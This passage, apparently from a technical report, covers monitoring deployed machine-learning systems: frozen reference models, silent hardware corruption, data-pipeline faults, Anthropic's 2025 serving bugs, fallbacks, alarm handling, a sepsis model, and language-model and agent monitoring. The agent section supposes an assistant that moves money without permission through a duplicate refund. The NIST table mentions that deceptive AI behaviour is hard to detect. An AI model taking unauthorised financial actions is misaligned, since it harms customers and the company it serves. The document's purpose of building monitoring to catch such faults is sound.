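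These results concern one simple adapter, and a different method, ORCA, improved the forecasts in all 12 combinations outside the weather data. The results are still a reason for caution about experiments that supply labels immediately, including Dasari's, because an update that helps when labels are immediate can do harm when they are delayed. The company would not have discovered this harm by monitoring only the adapting system, since it needs the frozen model's errors for comparison.

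A frozen copy of the model also preserves evidence of change. Han and colleagues introduced a large, lasting change into the data. The adapter adjusted within 96 steps, so its errors returned to normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. Within 960 steps, a detector that used the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 runs without a change. The same detector raised no alarms when it used the adapter's errors. Adapting is the right response to a genuine change, but if a sensor has broken, the adapter learns to reproduce the faulty readings. Its own errors look normal in both cases.

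The payment company could score every payment with both the frozen and the updated model. Suppose each model flags 200 payments a day, including 150 that both flag. Checking the 100 payments that only one model flagged is enough to show which model catches more fraud, because the two treat all other payments alike. If phone calls reveal 25 frauds among the 50 payments that only the frozen model flagged, and 10 among the 50 that only the updated model flagged, the frozen model catches 15 more frauds a day. The company learns this without knowing either model's recall or waiting 60 days.

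Before any labels arrive, a high rate of disagreement between the updated model and the original is a useful warning that the updated model has moved far from the original, but it doesn't show which is right. Lim and colleagues' method already measures this rate and uses it to adjust how quickly the moving average changes for its resets.

Keeping a frozen copy of the model adds moderately to storage and computing time. For ResNet-50, the number of stored parameters doubles from about 26 to 51 million, and the system scores each input twice. The frozen model's errors can also be dependent, as the 45 false crossings show, so a monitor that uses them needs thresholds tested on unchanged data.

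The frozen copy of the original model eventually becomes outdated. After two years of new shops and new kinds of fraud, outperforming it may be too easy a test. The company can then replace it with a frozen copy of a newer version that has performed well on labeled payments. It shouldn't do this after every update, because the reference would drift along with the model.

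## Tolerating faults in hardware, data pipelines and serving software

A model that adapts to a broken sensor hides the problem instead of repairing it. Reliability engineers distinguish three stages of such a problem:

- A fault is a defect in some part of the system, such as a damaged circuit or a mistake in the code.
- An error is a wrong value that the fault produces while the system runs.
- A failure is a wrong result that reaches the user.

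For example, a software update makes a shop's payment terminal send amounts in cents instead of euros, which is a fault. A payment of 40 euros then enters the fraud model as 4,000, which is an error. If the company blocks the payment because of it, the customer experiences a failure. Some errors don't cause failures. If the fraud score stays below the cut-off, the company makes the same decision as it would have with the right amount.

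Fault tolerance means keeping faults from becoming failures, or at least limiting the damage. The company running the system detects the error, isolates the faulty part so that it can't affect anything else, and recovers, for instance by undoing an update or repeating a calculation on another machine. A genuine purchase of 4,000 euros may look as unusual as an erroneous one, but it is an anomalous input, so there is nothing to repair.

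### Why learned models hide faults

Ordinary software often stops when given a wrong value. For example, a program that looks up a customer by account number reports an error if the account does not exist. A fraud model instead computes a score between 0 and 1 from whatever numbers it receives, so a wrong transaction amount still produces a plausible score. So does a wrong weight (one of the model's fitted parameters).

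Computers often store a weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value is

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. A hardware fault that flips a single bit can have very different effects:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
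| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The last flip changes the weight by about 6 × 10^−8, which is harmless. The first makes it larger than any sensible weight. If all the model's weights normally lie between −2 and 2, the company can catch this error with a quick range check that rejects any value outside those limits. But the check catches only one of the 32 possible flips, and it accepts a weight that has doubled, changed sign or been reduced almost to zero.

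Silent data corruption is a wrong computed or stored value that triggers no error message. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines it in a language model's cache. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the serving software computes the intermediate results for that text once and keeps a single copy. One flipped bit in that copy can therefore affect every request that uses it. The researchers tested all 16 bit positions of the cached numbers in 2,400 trials. At 13 positions, the output changed but stayed coherent, so nobody could recognise the damage without a clean answer for comparison. They propose an integrity check before each batch of requests, which detects any single flipped bit and barely slows the service.

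A changed answer may still be right. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) found that when the flip hit the first fraction bit, 2.3% of changes on programming tasks turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 6% on multiple-choice questions and 59% on short factual questions. The gap may exist because there are many ways to write a correct program, while changing a one-word answer usually makes it wrong. In another test, the model had to refuse certain requests, and with 11 of 30 flips it gave the required refusal but then added a medical claim.

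Testers can also miss damage by looking only at the final answer. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) flipped bits in the running sums of a medical language model, using 43 exam questions it had answered correctly. Flips in the lower 24 bits had no effect, but flips in the top eight changed the generated text in 85% of 86 trials and the chosen answer in only 6%. The model gave its answer letter before the error could spread through the text, so the 6% may not apply to tasks where the answer comes last.

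Flipping a single bit is a convenient test, but real circuits often fail in other ways. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Some faults turned values into zero or infinity, and those that flipped bits usually flipped several at once.

### Checksums and repeated calculations

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and there is a cheap way to check a product C = AB. Let 1 stand for a column of ones, so that C1 gives the sum of each row of C. Then

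C1 = A(B1)

The right-hand side gives the same sums without using C. For example:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums of 41 and 93.
- B's row sums are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93.

If a fault turns the 50 into 54, the second row of C adds up to 97 instead of 93. A similar check shows that the second column is also 4 too high. The wrong entry is where that row and column meet, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

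Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, while the check takes about n². With n in the thousands, the check adds far less than 1% to the arithmetic, although storing and moving the checksums adds further overhead. The check misses two errors in the same row that cancel out. It also misses a weight that was wrong before the multiplication, because both sides of the equation use the same wrong value.

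Rounding is a bigger obstacle in practice. Many models store results in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can't represent any number between 256 and 258. A row of 1,000 results of about that size has a total rounding error of around 18, which would hide a corruption of 10 in one entry. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons why checksums are hard to deploy. The other is that the multiplication code usually belongs to a chip maker's closed library, which the company can't modify.

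The most general check is to repeat the calculation and compare the results. Running everything twice doubles the amount of computation, and if the results differ, the company doesn't know which is wrong. A third result can show which one is wrong. The repetition should run on a different chip, because a permanently damaged circuit may produce the same error both times. Repetition won't catch a software bug that all the copies share.

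The payment company could reduce the cost by recomputing a random 1% of its scores on a second machine. If the first machine corrupts one score in 1,000, it produces ten wrong scores a day, and the check finds one every ten days on average. By then about 100 payments have received a wrong score.

Repeated calculations must also give identical results on healthy machines. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Engineers must therefore fix the order of operations, or they can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a damaged chip or from ordinary rounding.

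### Silent corruption in large clusters

Most field data on silent corruption come from training large language models, which keeps thousands of GPUs busy for weeks. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. Their monitor, which slowed training by 0.86%, found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three had caused a visible training failure.

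At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Figures from other operators are similar. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, cite a report from Meta in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, and silent GPU corruption accounted for 1.4% of the failures, or about one case every eight days. They add that Google sees one every one to two weeks. All these numbers include only the corruption that somebody noticed.

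During training, the ByteDance monitor computes checksums from the 32-bit running sums, before the chip rounds them to 16 bits. It also compares the two results of calculations that training already repeats to save memory. When a checksum looks suspicious, the monitor repeats that calculation later, while the GPU would otherwise be idle. Checksums computed from the 32-bit sums detected nearly all of a set of small artificial faults, whereas faults had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for comparable detection from the rounded results.

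Lei and colleagues then ran this monitor and the chip maker's own diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults. Given ten training runs on each machine, the monitor identified all eight, while the diagnostic tests identified two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diagnostic tests, because every machine had passed offline tests before joining the cluster, but it does show that such tests let faulty machines through. During the deployment, the monitor missed at least one faulty GPU, in a part of the network that it didn't cover.

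Zheng and colleagues, who also worked with ByteDance, studied 23 defective GPUs. The usual stress tests missed more than 60% of them. Some GPUs made a mistake every time they repeated the calculation that had exposed the fault, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Many failed only for certain operations or ranges of input values, so they could pass a generic test that used other numbers.

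Testing GPUs before installation is also not enough, because they wear out. Only a quarter of the defects appeared before deployment, while another quarter appeared within two months and 40% after about a year. Temperatures, clock speeds and error counts from error-correcting memory showed no warning signs. This memory stores extra bits that reveal changes in stored data, but it doesn't check arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues say memory did not cause the corruption they saw, but Lei and colleagues found one flipped bit in GPU memory that this protection had failed to report.

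Finding the faulty chip can take longer than noticing the problem. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state, and the loss jumped in only some runs, at a different step each time. Engineers usually suspect their own code first. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug that isn't there.

More detailed checks locate a fault more precisely but slow training more. Checking results only when machines exchange data slowed training by 4.3%, while checking after every operation slowed it by 684%. Detailed measurement also lowered the error rate of two faulty GPUs, which made the fault harder to find. Zheng and colleagues therefore start with the coarse check. They give two groups of machines the same data, find the part of the cluster where the results differ, and remove it so that training can resume. They then search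 that part in detail. The system has handled 40 incidents, and training typically resumes within an hour of isolating the faulty part.

Meta uses a similar approach for its AMD GPUs. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the company compares the results of all GPUs in a machine and automatically removes the machine from use if one GPU disagrees with all the others. This check caught more than twice as much silent corruption as AMD's tool. For its wider fleet, Meta (2025) describes thorough tests during maintenance, which take 45 to 60 days to reach every machine. It also describes shorter tests, lasting a few milliseconds to seconds, that run alongside normal work and cover the fleet in days.

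These studies provide little evidence of how often a bad chip makes a deployed model give a wrong answer. Running a fraud model takes far less computing power than training a language model, so the payment company may never see a case. But a single faulty server could corrupt scores for months, and Lei and colleagues found that most incidents in training caused no visible problem.

### Faults in the data pipeline

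For a company of this size, bad data are a more likely cause of trouble than bad chips. In the practitioner interviews described in the first section, faulty data was the dominant kind of failure. A schema check compares each record with a written description of what the model expects: the name and type of every field, the permitted values, and the share of records in which a field may be empty. A simple schema for the fraud model might look like this:

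| Field | Type | Permitted values | Empty at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in euros | Number | 0.01 to 50,000 | 0% |
| Currency | Text | Known currency codes | 0% |
| Payments in past hour | Whole number | 0 to 500 | 2% |

The check can catch missing fields the same day. Suppose the field that counts a card's payments in the past hour is normally empty for 0.5% of payments, and a software update deletes it for a bank that accounts for another 3%. The share of empty values rises to about 3.5%, which is over the limit. But many pipelines replace empty values with a default such as zero. If the company runs the check after that step, it finds no empty fields, even though the count may now be zero for a card that a thief has used ten times in the past hour.

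Changed units are harder to catch, because a payment of 40 euros sent in cents, as 4,000, is well within the permitted range. If every shop made this mistake, the median payment would rise a hundredfold and a check on the median would raise an alarm at once, but a single shop's mistake hardly moves the overall median. The company therefore has to compute the median for each shop or each version of the terminal software. It can also avoid the ambiguity by requiring every record to state its unit.

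A third kind of fault arises when the code that prepared the training data and the code that serves the live model compute a feature differently. For example, the training code might include the current payment when it counts payments in the past hour, while the serving code leaves it out. Every live value is one too low but still valid, so the schema check passes. A drift test can also miss the fault if the company took its reference data from the live system, because that data contains the same error.

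To find such a disagreement, the company can store the inputs that the live model received, run the training code on the same payments, and compare the two sets of values. If the values differ on 1% of payments, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mismatch. This comparison needs no fraud labels. It fails only if the training and serving code contain the same mistake, or if someone has since corrected the raw data.

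Strict checks also cause false alarms. A new currency code may be a fault, or it may come from the company's first sale in a new country. If the sale is real, rejecting the record would block a legitimate customer, so the company might use a simpler rule to handle such payments while someone looks into them. A schema written from old data needs an update whenever the business changes.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

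In August and September 2025, three faults in serving software made Anthropic's Claude models worse without stopping them from answering. The first section described the start of one of them, the routing error. Anthropic's postmortem of that September gives the following details for the company's own service:

| Fault | Models | Known period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts |
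| Wrong server setting | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious mistakes in code |
| Same setting | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Same as above |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; Haiku 3.5 until 4 September, Opus 3 until 12 September | The most likely next word could drop out |

The routing error sent at least one message to the wrong kind of server for about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period. The system tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server, so some users had much worse results than others. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own service on 16 September and Amazon's cloud service on 18 September, six weeks after the error began.

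The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its servers occasionally lost the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could give different tokens the highest probability. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

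But the workaround had also hidden a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, and it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model settings. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method that was slightly slower.

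Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it released changes to a small group of users first. The postmortem gives several reasons why these checks did not reveal the problem sooner. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

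The routing error was hard to see in average quality. As a rough calculation, if Claude normally succeeds at 80% of tasks and misrouting a request lowers its chance of success by ten percentage points, then misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall success rate by 0.08 points. Anthropic would have had to grade over two million requests to distinguish that drop from chance at three standard deviations. A direct check that compares each request's length with the type of server handling it could have caught the first misrouted request. But such a check works only if someone anticipates the fault, so it can't replace measuring quality.

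User reports prompted the investigation and later helped to identify the problem with Opus 3. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for all the causes it had found. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Of these changes, continuous evaluation addresses the routing error most directly, because a test on a separate server can't reveal that live requests are going to the wrong place.

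### Falling back to a simpler system

Anthropic could undo its faulty changes once it had found them. Some systems need a safe way to continue before anyone knows the cause. One established design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

1. A complex controller, which performs best but which engineers can't fully verify.
2. A simple controller, which performs worse but which they have tested thoroughly.
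3. A monitor that hands control to the simple controller when the complex one behaves unsafely.

As in the earlier braking example, the switch must come while the simple controller can still prevent harm.

The payment company's fallback could be a few fixed rules, such as blocking large payments from new cards abroad. Suppose these rules catch 50 of the day's 100 frauds and block 250 honest customers. With the costs used earlier, 100 for a missed fraud and 10 for blocking an honest payment, a day looks like this:

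| System | Missed frauds | Honest payments blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working model | 20 | 120 | 3,200 |
| Fixed rules | 50 | 250 | 7,500 |
| Broken model that flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Broken model that flags everything | 0 | 9,900 | 99,000 |

The rules are better than either broken model but much worse than a working one, so a false alarm is expensive. If the model may have stopped flagging payments, the company should switch to the rules only when the estimated probability of a fault is above 63%. If the model may be flagging everything, a probability of 5% is enough. The right alarm threshold depends on the suspected fault.

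A fallback must not be affected by the fault that triggered it. If an update has corrupted the payment amounts, fallback rules that use those amounts will fail along with the model. The company also has to test the fallback regularly, since rules that nobody has run for a year may no longer work with the current software. The next section covers whether a person or a program should switch to the fallback.

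The monitor can crash too. A system that fails open then keeps running without monitoring, and one that fails closed stops. For a robot arm beside a person, stopping is usually safer. For the payment company, refusing every payment would cost 99,000 a day, so it would do better to keep the model running and repair the monitor quickly.

### Experiments that remove monitoring or recovery

The most direct way to find out what a monitor contributes is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time and measure what changes. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran one on a simulated robot arm with a moving base. Their software checks each action before the robot starts it. During the action, an "execution watcher" looks for violations, such as too much force or a person coming too close. If something goes wrong, a recovery manager can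 retry the action or return the robot to a safe state.

| Version | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe actions that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 58.5% | 24.1% | 93.0% |
| Without the watcher | 0% | 100% | 89.9% |
| Without the recovery manager | 57.8% | 24.8% | 31.1% |

The zero is expected, because checking an action before it starts can't reveal a person who walks in halfway through. It is also built into the simulation, because the watcher detects each violation with a probability that the researchers set in advance, and no other part of the system checks for violations at that stage. The table therefore doesn't measure how well a real watcher would perform.

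The effect of the recovery manager is more informative, since some recoveries succeed without it. But recovery barely changed when the watcher was missing. The researchers tested recovery with a separate set of failures, such as a failed grasp, and recovery in the simulation doesn't depend on the watcher. A real robot has to notice a problem before it can respond, so losing the watcher would probably also reduce recovery.

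*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested a program that answers questions in 30 steps by searching for texts. From the fifth step, the search tool received a query for a different question, so it returned genuine but irrelevant texts. The monitor measured how far each text was from what the program expected and raised an alarm when the average distance over three steps was too high. The program could then switch to another way of obtaining evidence, give new evidence less weight, or return to an earlier state.

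| Version | Episodes with the problem detected | Recoveries among detected cases |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery mechanisms | 7% | 0% |
| Complete system | 79% | 3% |
| Without the tool fallback | 78% | 0% |
| Without returning to an earlier state | 100% | 11% |
| Without reducing the weight of new evidence | 100% | 19% |

Without the tool fallback, the monitor still detected the problem in 78% of episodes, but the program never recovered. This fits the view that detection is of little use without another source of evidence, but the complete system recovered in only about three episodes, if each version ran on the same 120, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Removing either of the other two mechanisms made recovery more common, so the three mechanisms worked poorly together. "Recovery" also meant only that the texts matched the program's expectations again, which doesn't guarantee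 a right answer.

In both experiments, the researchers designed the test settings and chose and inserted the faults. The results support the distinction between detecting a fault and recovering from it, but the percentages don't predict how a deployed system would perform.

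## Responding to alarms, and how monitoring works in practice

An alarm helps only if someone knows how to respond to it. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held workshops on monitoring deployed AI. Rao and colleagues report that one workshop participant found it unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly.

### What an alarm should specify

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists what engineers should write down for every condition they monitor. The payment company could fill in the list like this for two of its alarms:

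| | Far too many flags | Scores out of calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | About 2% of payments get a flag | The scores add up to the number of frauds |
| Signal | Flags among the last 100 payments, updated after each payment | Frauds divided by the sum of scores, for the newest week of labels |
| Threshold | More than 15 | Below 0.85 or above 1.15 |
| Response | Switch to the fixed fallback rules | Re-estimate the intercept and test it on other labels |
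| Deadline | One minute | One week |
| Who decides | A program, then the engineer on call | The head of fraud risk |

Whether a person or a program should switch to the fixed rules depends partly on the costs from the previous section. If the model is flagging every payment, switching saves about 3,800 an hour, while switching on a false alarm costs about 180 an hour. A program should therefore switch at once, and an engineer can reverse the decision later. If the model may have stopped flagging anything, the rules save only about 100 an hour, so an engineer can spend half an hour checking first, at a cost of about 50.

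Speed matters more for robots. The framework leaves collisions and loss of balance to automatic protection because people react too slowly, and it leaves ambiguous or high-consequence decisions to people when there is enough time. A stop button offers little protection if the operator lacks the information, training or time to use it. Whoever takes over needs to know the robot's current state, the hazard, the available actions and how much time remains. The handover should also be explicit, since otherwise the operator may wait for the automatic system to act while it waits for the operator.

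The specification should also cover how the system returns to normal operation. Under the framework, normal operation resumes only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the system's permission to act. The framework also limits repeated automatic recovery attempts. Without that limit, the payment company's software could keep switching between the model and the rules while the fault remained.

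### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause, on how fast the harm grows and on what the company can undo.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The cause is unknown and the harm grows slowly | Flags rise from 200 to 240 a day |
| Correct the data | An input is missing or wrong | A terminal sends cents instead of euros |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks payments well, but its probabilities are off | A card leak doubles fraud |
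| Roll back | The trouble began with a release | Flags halve within an hour of an update |
| Retrain | The relation between input and answer has changed, and labels from the new conditions exist | Thieves move to small grocery purchases |
| Restrict use | The model fails only on some inputs | Fixed rules handle a new payment method |
| Switch off | The fallback does better than the model | The model flags everything |

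Suppose the daily count of flags doubles to 400 just after a software release. The company can run the previous version of the whole system on the same raw payments. If the old version flags 200, the release caused the rise and a rollback will fix it. If both versions flag 400, the payments themselves have changed, or the fault lies upstream of both, and a rollback won't help. The company can then check whether the extra flags come from one shop, one bank or one version of the terminal software.

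Retraining is a poor first response because it is slow and can fit the model to faulty data. A system that retrains automatically after an alarm also skips diagnosing the cause. According to the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, the automatic responses in the literature are mainly retraining and guardrails, which are programs that block or edit forbidden output. Both usually carry out a preset action rather than one chosen to fit the cause.

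The review proposes a catalogue that links each diagnosed cause, and its severity, to a suitable action. A new action would begin as a recommendation to the engineer on call. Later the system could carry it out with a person's approval, and the action would become automatic only once it had proved correct. The company would also have to check whether the problem came back and whether the action had damaged anything else.

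In an emergency, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends stabilising the situation first, then preserving evidence, finding the causes, correcting them and testing the correction before the system returns to service. The payment company should save the affected payments, scores and software versions when it rolls back, or it may never be able to reproduce the fault. The framework also recommends recording near misses, repeated retries and human corrections, since these can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm.

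### Evidence on monitoring in practice

Many products offer monitoring, but few sources evaluate it in live production. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from "grey literature", such as company websites and unpublished papers. Of the 78 that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation. Another 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, of which 22 used stored datasets and two were user studies. The remaining nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

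Of the 45 unevaluated claims, 42 come from the grey literature. The monitoring company Superwise, for example, reports that its product has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. That figure measures how much customers use the product, but not how many faults it found, how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

The sources also concentrate on the early steps of the monitoring loop. Most detection methods run automatically, while people still do much of the diagnosis. Finding the root cause across several components was the most common challenge, raised in 31 sources, but few approaches address it. The review divides a system into five layers, from data preparation to the application that uses the output. No source covers monitoring of all five layers, and only eight cover four. Only two cover monitoring for concept drift, which tests on the inputs can miss entirely.

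These counts of publications are a better guide to the public evidence than to what companies do, because a company may do far more monitoring than it writes about. The researchers also searched only the first 200 Google results and did not exclude sources for poor quality.

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, and 77% said they monitored their systems in production. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which they cite, found that most production models had no monitoring. Both results can be true, because a person who monitors one model may leave several others unmonitored.

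Finding and fixing a problem took less than a day for 16% of participants and one or two days for 44%. About 40% needed at least three days, and some needed more than a week. These times are self-reported and cover only problems that somebody noticed. The survey could not count a fault like the pipeline filter in the first section, which went unseen for months, until someone discovered it.

Only 34% of participants, or about 31 people, answered the question about challenges. Extra work and cost made up 40% of the problems they named, including time spent learning tools and dealing with false alarms. Another 31% concerned set-up, such as choosing metrics and alert thresholds. Participants also described alert fatigue, in which people stop taking alarms seriously because too many are false or unimportant. Missing labels and poor data made up only 8%, which is surprising given how much depends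 on labels, although many participants were also monitoring response times and computing resources, which don't require labels.

Duplicate alarms add to the fatigue. If one of the fraud model's inputs arrives empty, the company may get separate alarms about that input, the scores and the number of flags. Grouping alarms that start together would give the engineer one case instead of three. Naveed and colleagues' review lists this grouping as an open problem. Asked what tools should improve, survey respondents most often chose automatic set-up of monitors (19% of selections), ahead of recommended fixes (12%).

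Rao and colleagues' report, *NIST AI 800-4*, covers a wider range of concerns. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, with particular attention to generative AI, and sorts monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question | A gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered over many machines |
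| Human factors | Is the output good and clear to people? | Little research on how users and systems influence each other |
| Security | Does the system withstand attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

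Some problems affect every category. Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and companies have little incentive to publish their incidents. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and those customers can't see inside the model. Monitoring can also invade privacy, because the most informative records are often people's own messages. The report collects opinions and published claims and doesn't measure how common each problem is.

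### A sepsis model in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, offers a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model by 2021, when Wong et al. published an external validation, meaning a test by researchers other than the developer.

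*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports, in a summary of the study, that the model had an AUC of 0.63. It raised an alert for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis (a recall of 33%). Its precision was 12%, so there were about seven false alerts for each correct one.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Results may have varied because this first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that a good result elsewhere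 applied to its own patients.

The timing of the inputs was another weakness. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on the model's scores for 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Some of the inputs, such as treatments, became available only once clinicians suspected sepsis. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered treatment looks accurate in a retrospective test but comes too late to warn the doctor. A hospital that monitors such a model should record when staff first acted and evaluate the scores from before then separately.

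Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on local data and that it combines many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. By comparison, TechTarget reports a mean AUC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model in a meta-analysis of external validations published up to August 2025.

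The new version probably ranks patients better, but it is unclear from the comparison which change helped, because Epic altered the algorithm, the training data and the definition of sepsis together, and the studies covered different hospitals. Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate every score separately or only each patient's highest score. A model that updates its score every hour produces 96 scores in a four-day stay, and if only the highest is used, a single high score late in the stay can make the whole stay count as a success.

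Even with the better AUCs, the 2026 study found low precision and many alerts. A model with an AUC in this range might catch 80% of sepsis cases and raise an alert for 20% of patients without sepsis. If 5% of patients have sepsis, only about 17% of its alerts are correct. The study advises hospitals to validate the model locally and to silence some alerts. If a patient stays above the threshold for a day, hourly scoring gives 24 alerts, and a 12-hour pause after each alert reduces that to two. The pause could hide a sudden deterioration, so a large further rise in the score should override it.

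Other clinical models degrade more slowly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four models that predict death in hospital, tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then gradually declined. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the original data into training and test parts, poorly predicted how long they would last. That makes sense, since every part comes from the same period.

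### Language models

Suppose the payment company adds a language-model assistant that answers customers' questions. A card dispute eventually shows whether a fraud score was right, but the company gets no similar feedback on an answer about refunds. Many different answers may be acceptable, and a fluent one may be false. Developers therefore often grade the answers with a language-model judge of the kind described earlier.

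The grader can change too. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are bad, and the grader flags 80% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. It flags about 8.8% of all answers. If an update makes the grader flag 10% of the good answers, the total rises to 13.5%, even though the assistant is as good as before. A stricter assistant policy or a real decline in quality could produce the same rise.

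To tell these apart, the company can keep a fixed set of 500 answers that people have graded and run the grader on it every day. With 475 good answers in the set, the update would raise the number of false flags from about 24 to 48, far more than chance would explain. The company also has to add newly graded answers regularly, because a grader that still does well on last year's questions may fail on this year's. The correction method from the section on estimating performance also works here, with the grader as the second model and a small sample of human grades as the labels.

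Public evidence on such graders is limited. Naveed and colleagues' review draws on 50 sources on generative AI, 33 of which are tool websites. The review finds little testing of whether graders agree with users and experts, or whether they stay reliable as conditions change.

Many companies also rent their language model from a provider, which may change it without telling them. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 was given the same radiology exam questions again after several months and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model had changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If two runs on the same day differed on 15% of questions, for example, a later change in the model would explain only about ten percentage points of the difference.

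The company can measure this by sending a fixed set of questions every day, several times each, and comparing the variation between days with the variation within a day. If the provider offers dated versions, the company can also stay on one version until it has tested the next. Neither method fully covers the systems around the model. The routing error at Anthropic, for instance, affected only some requests and left the model itself unchanged.

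### Agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine or a payment system. Checking only its last message can miss a serious fault. If the company's assistant refunds a customer twice, notices the mistake and reverses one refund, the final balance is correct but the assistant has moved money without permission. In their review, Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the whole trajectory: which tools the agent used, with what inputs, and whether it repeated itself or stopped early.

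Small error rates accumulate over a trajectory. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the task succeeds 82% of the time. Under the same assumption, a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step raises at least one alarm in 18% of faultless tasks. The threshold therefore has to be set for whole tasks, much as the engine monitor described earlier needed calibration on whole histories.

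Tracing a fault is also harder, because an early mistake can surface many steps later. An agent might read an outdated refund policy at step 3, apply it correctly at step 9 and send the wrong amount at step 15. Engineers would need to correct the policy document, even though the harm appears in the payment. The review suggests giving each request an identifier that follows it through every model call and tool, so engineers can reconstruct the path, and planting faults to test whether a monitor finds the first wrong step.

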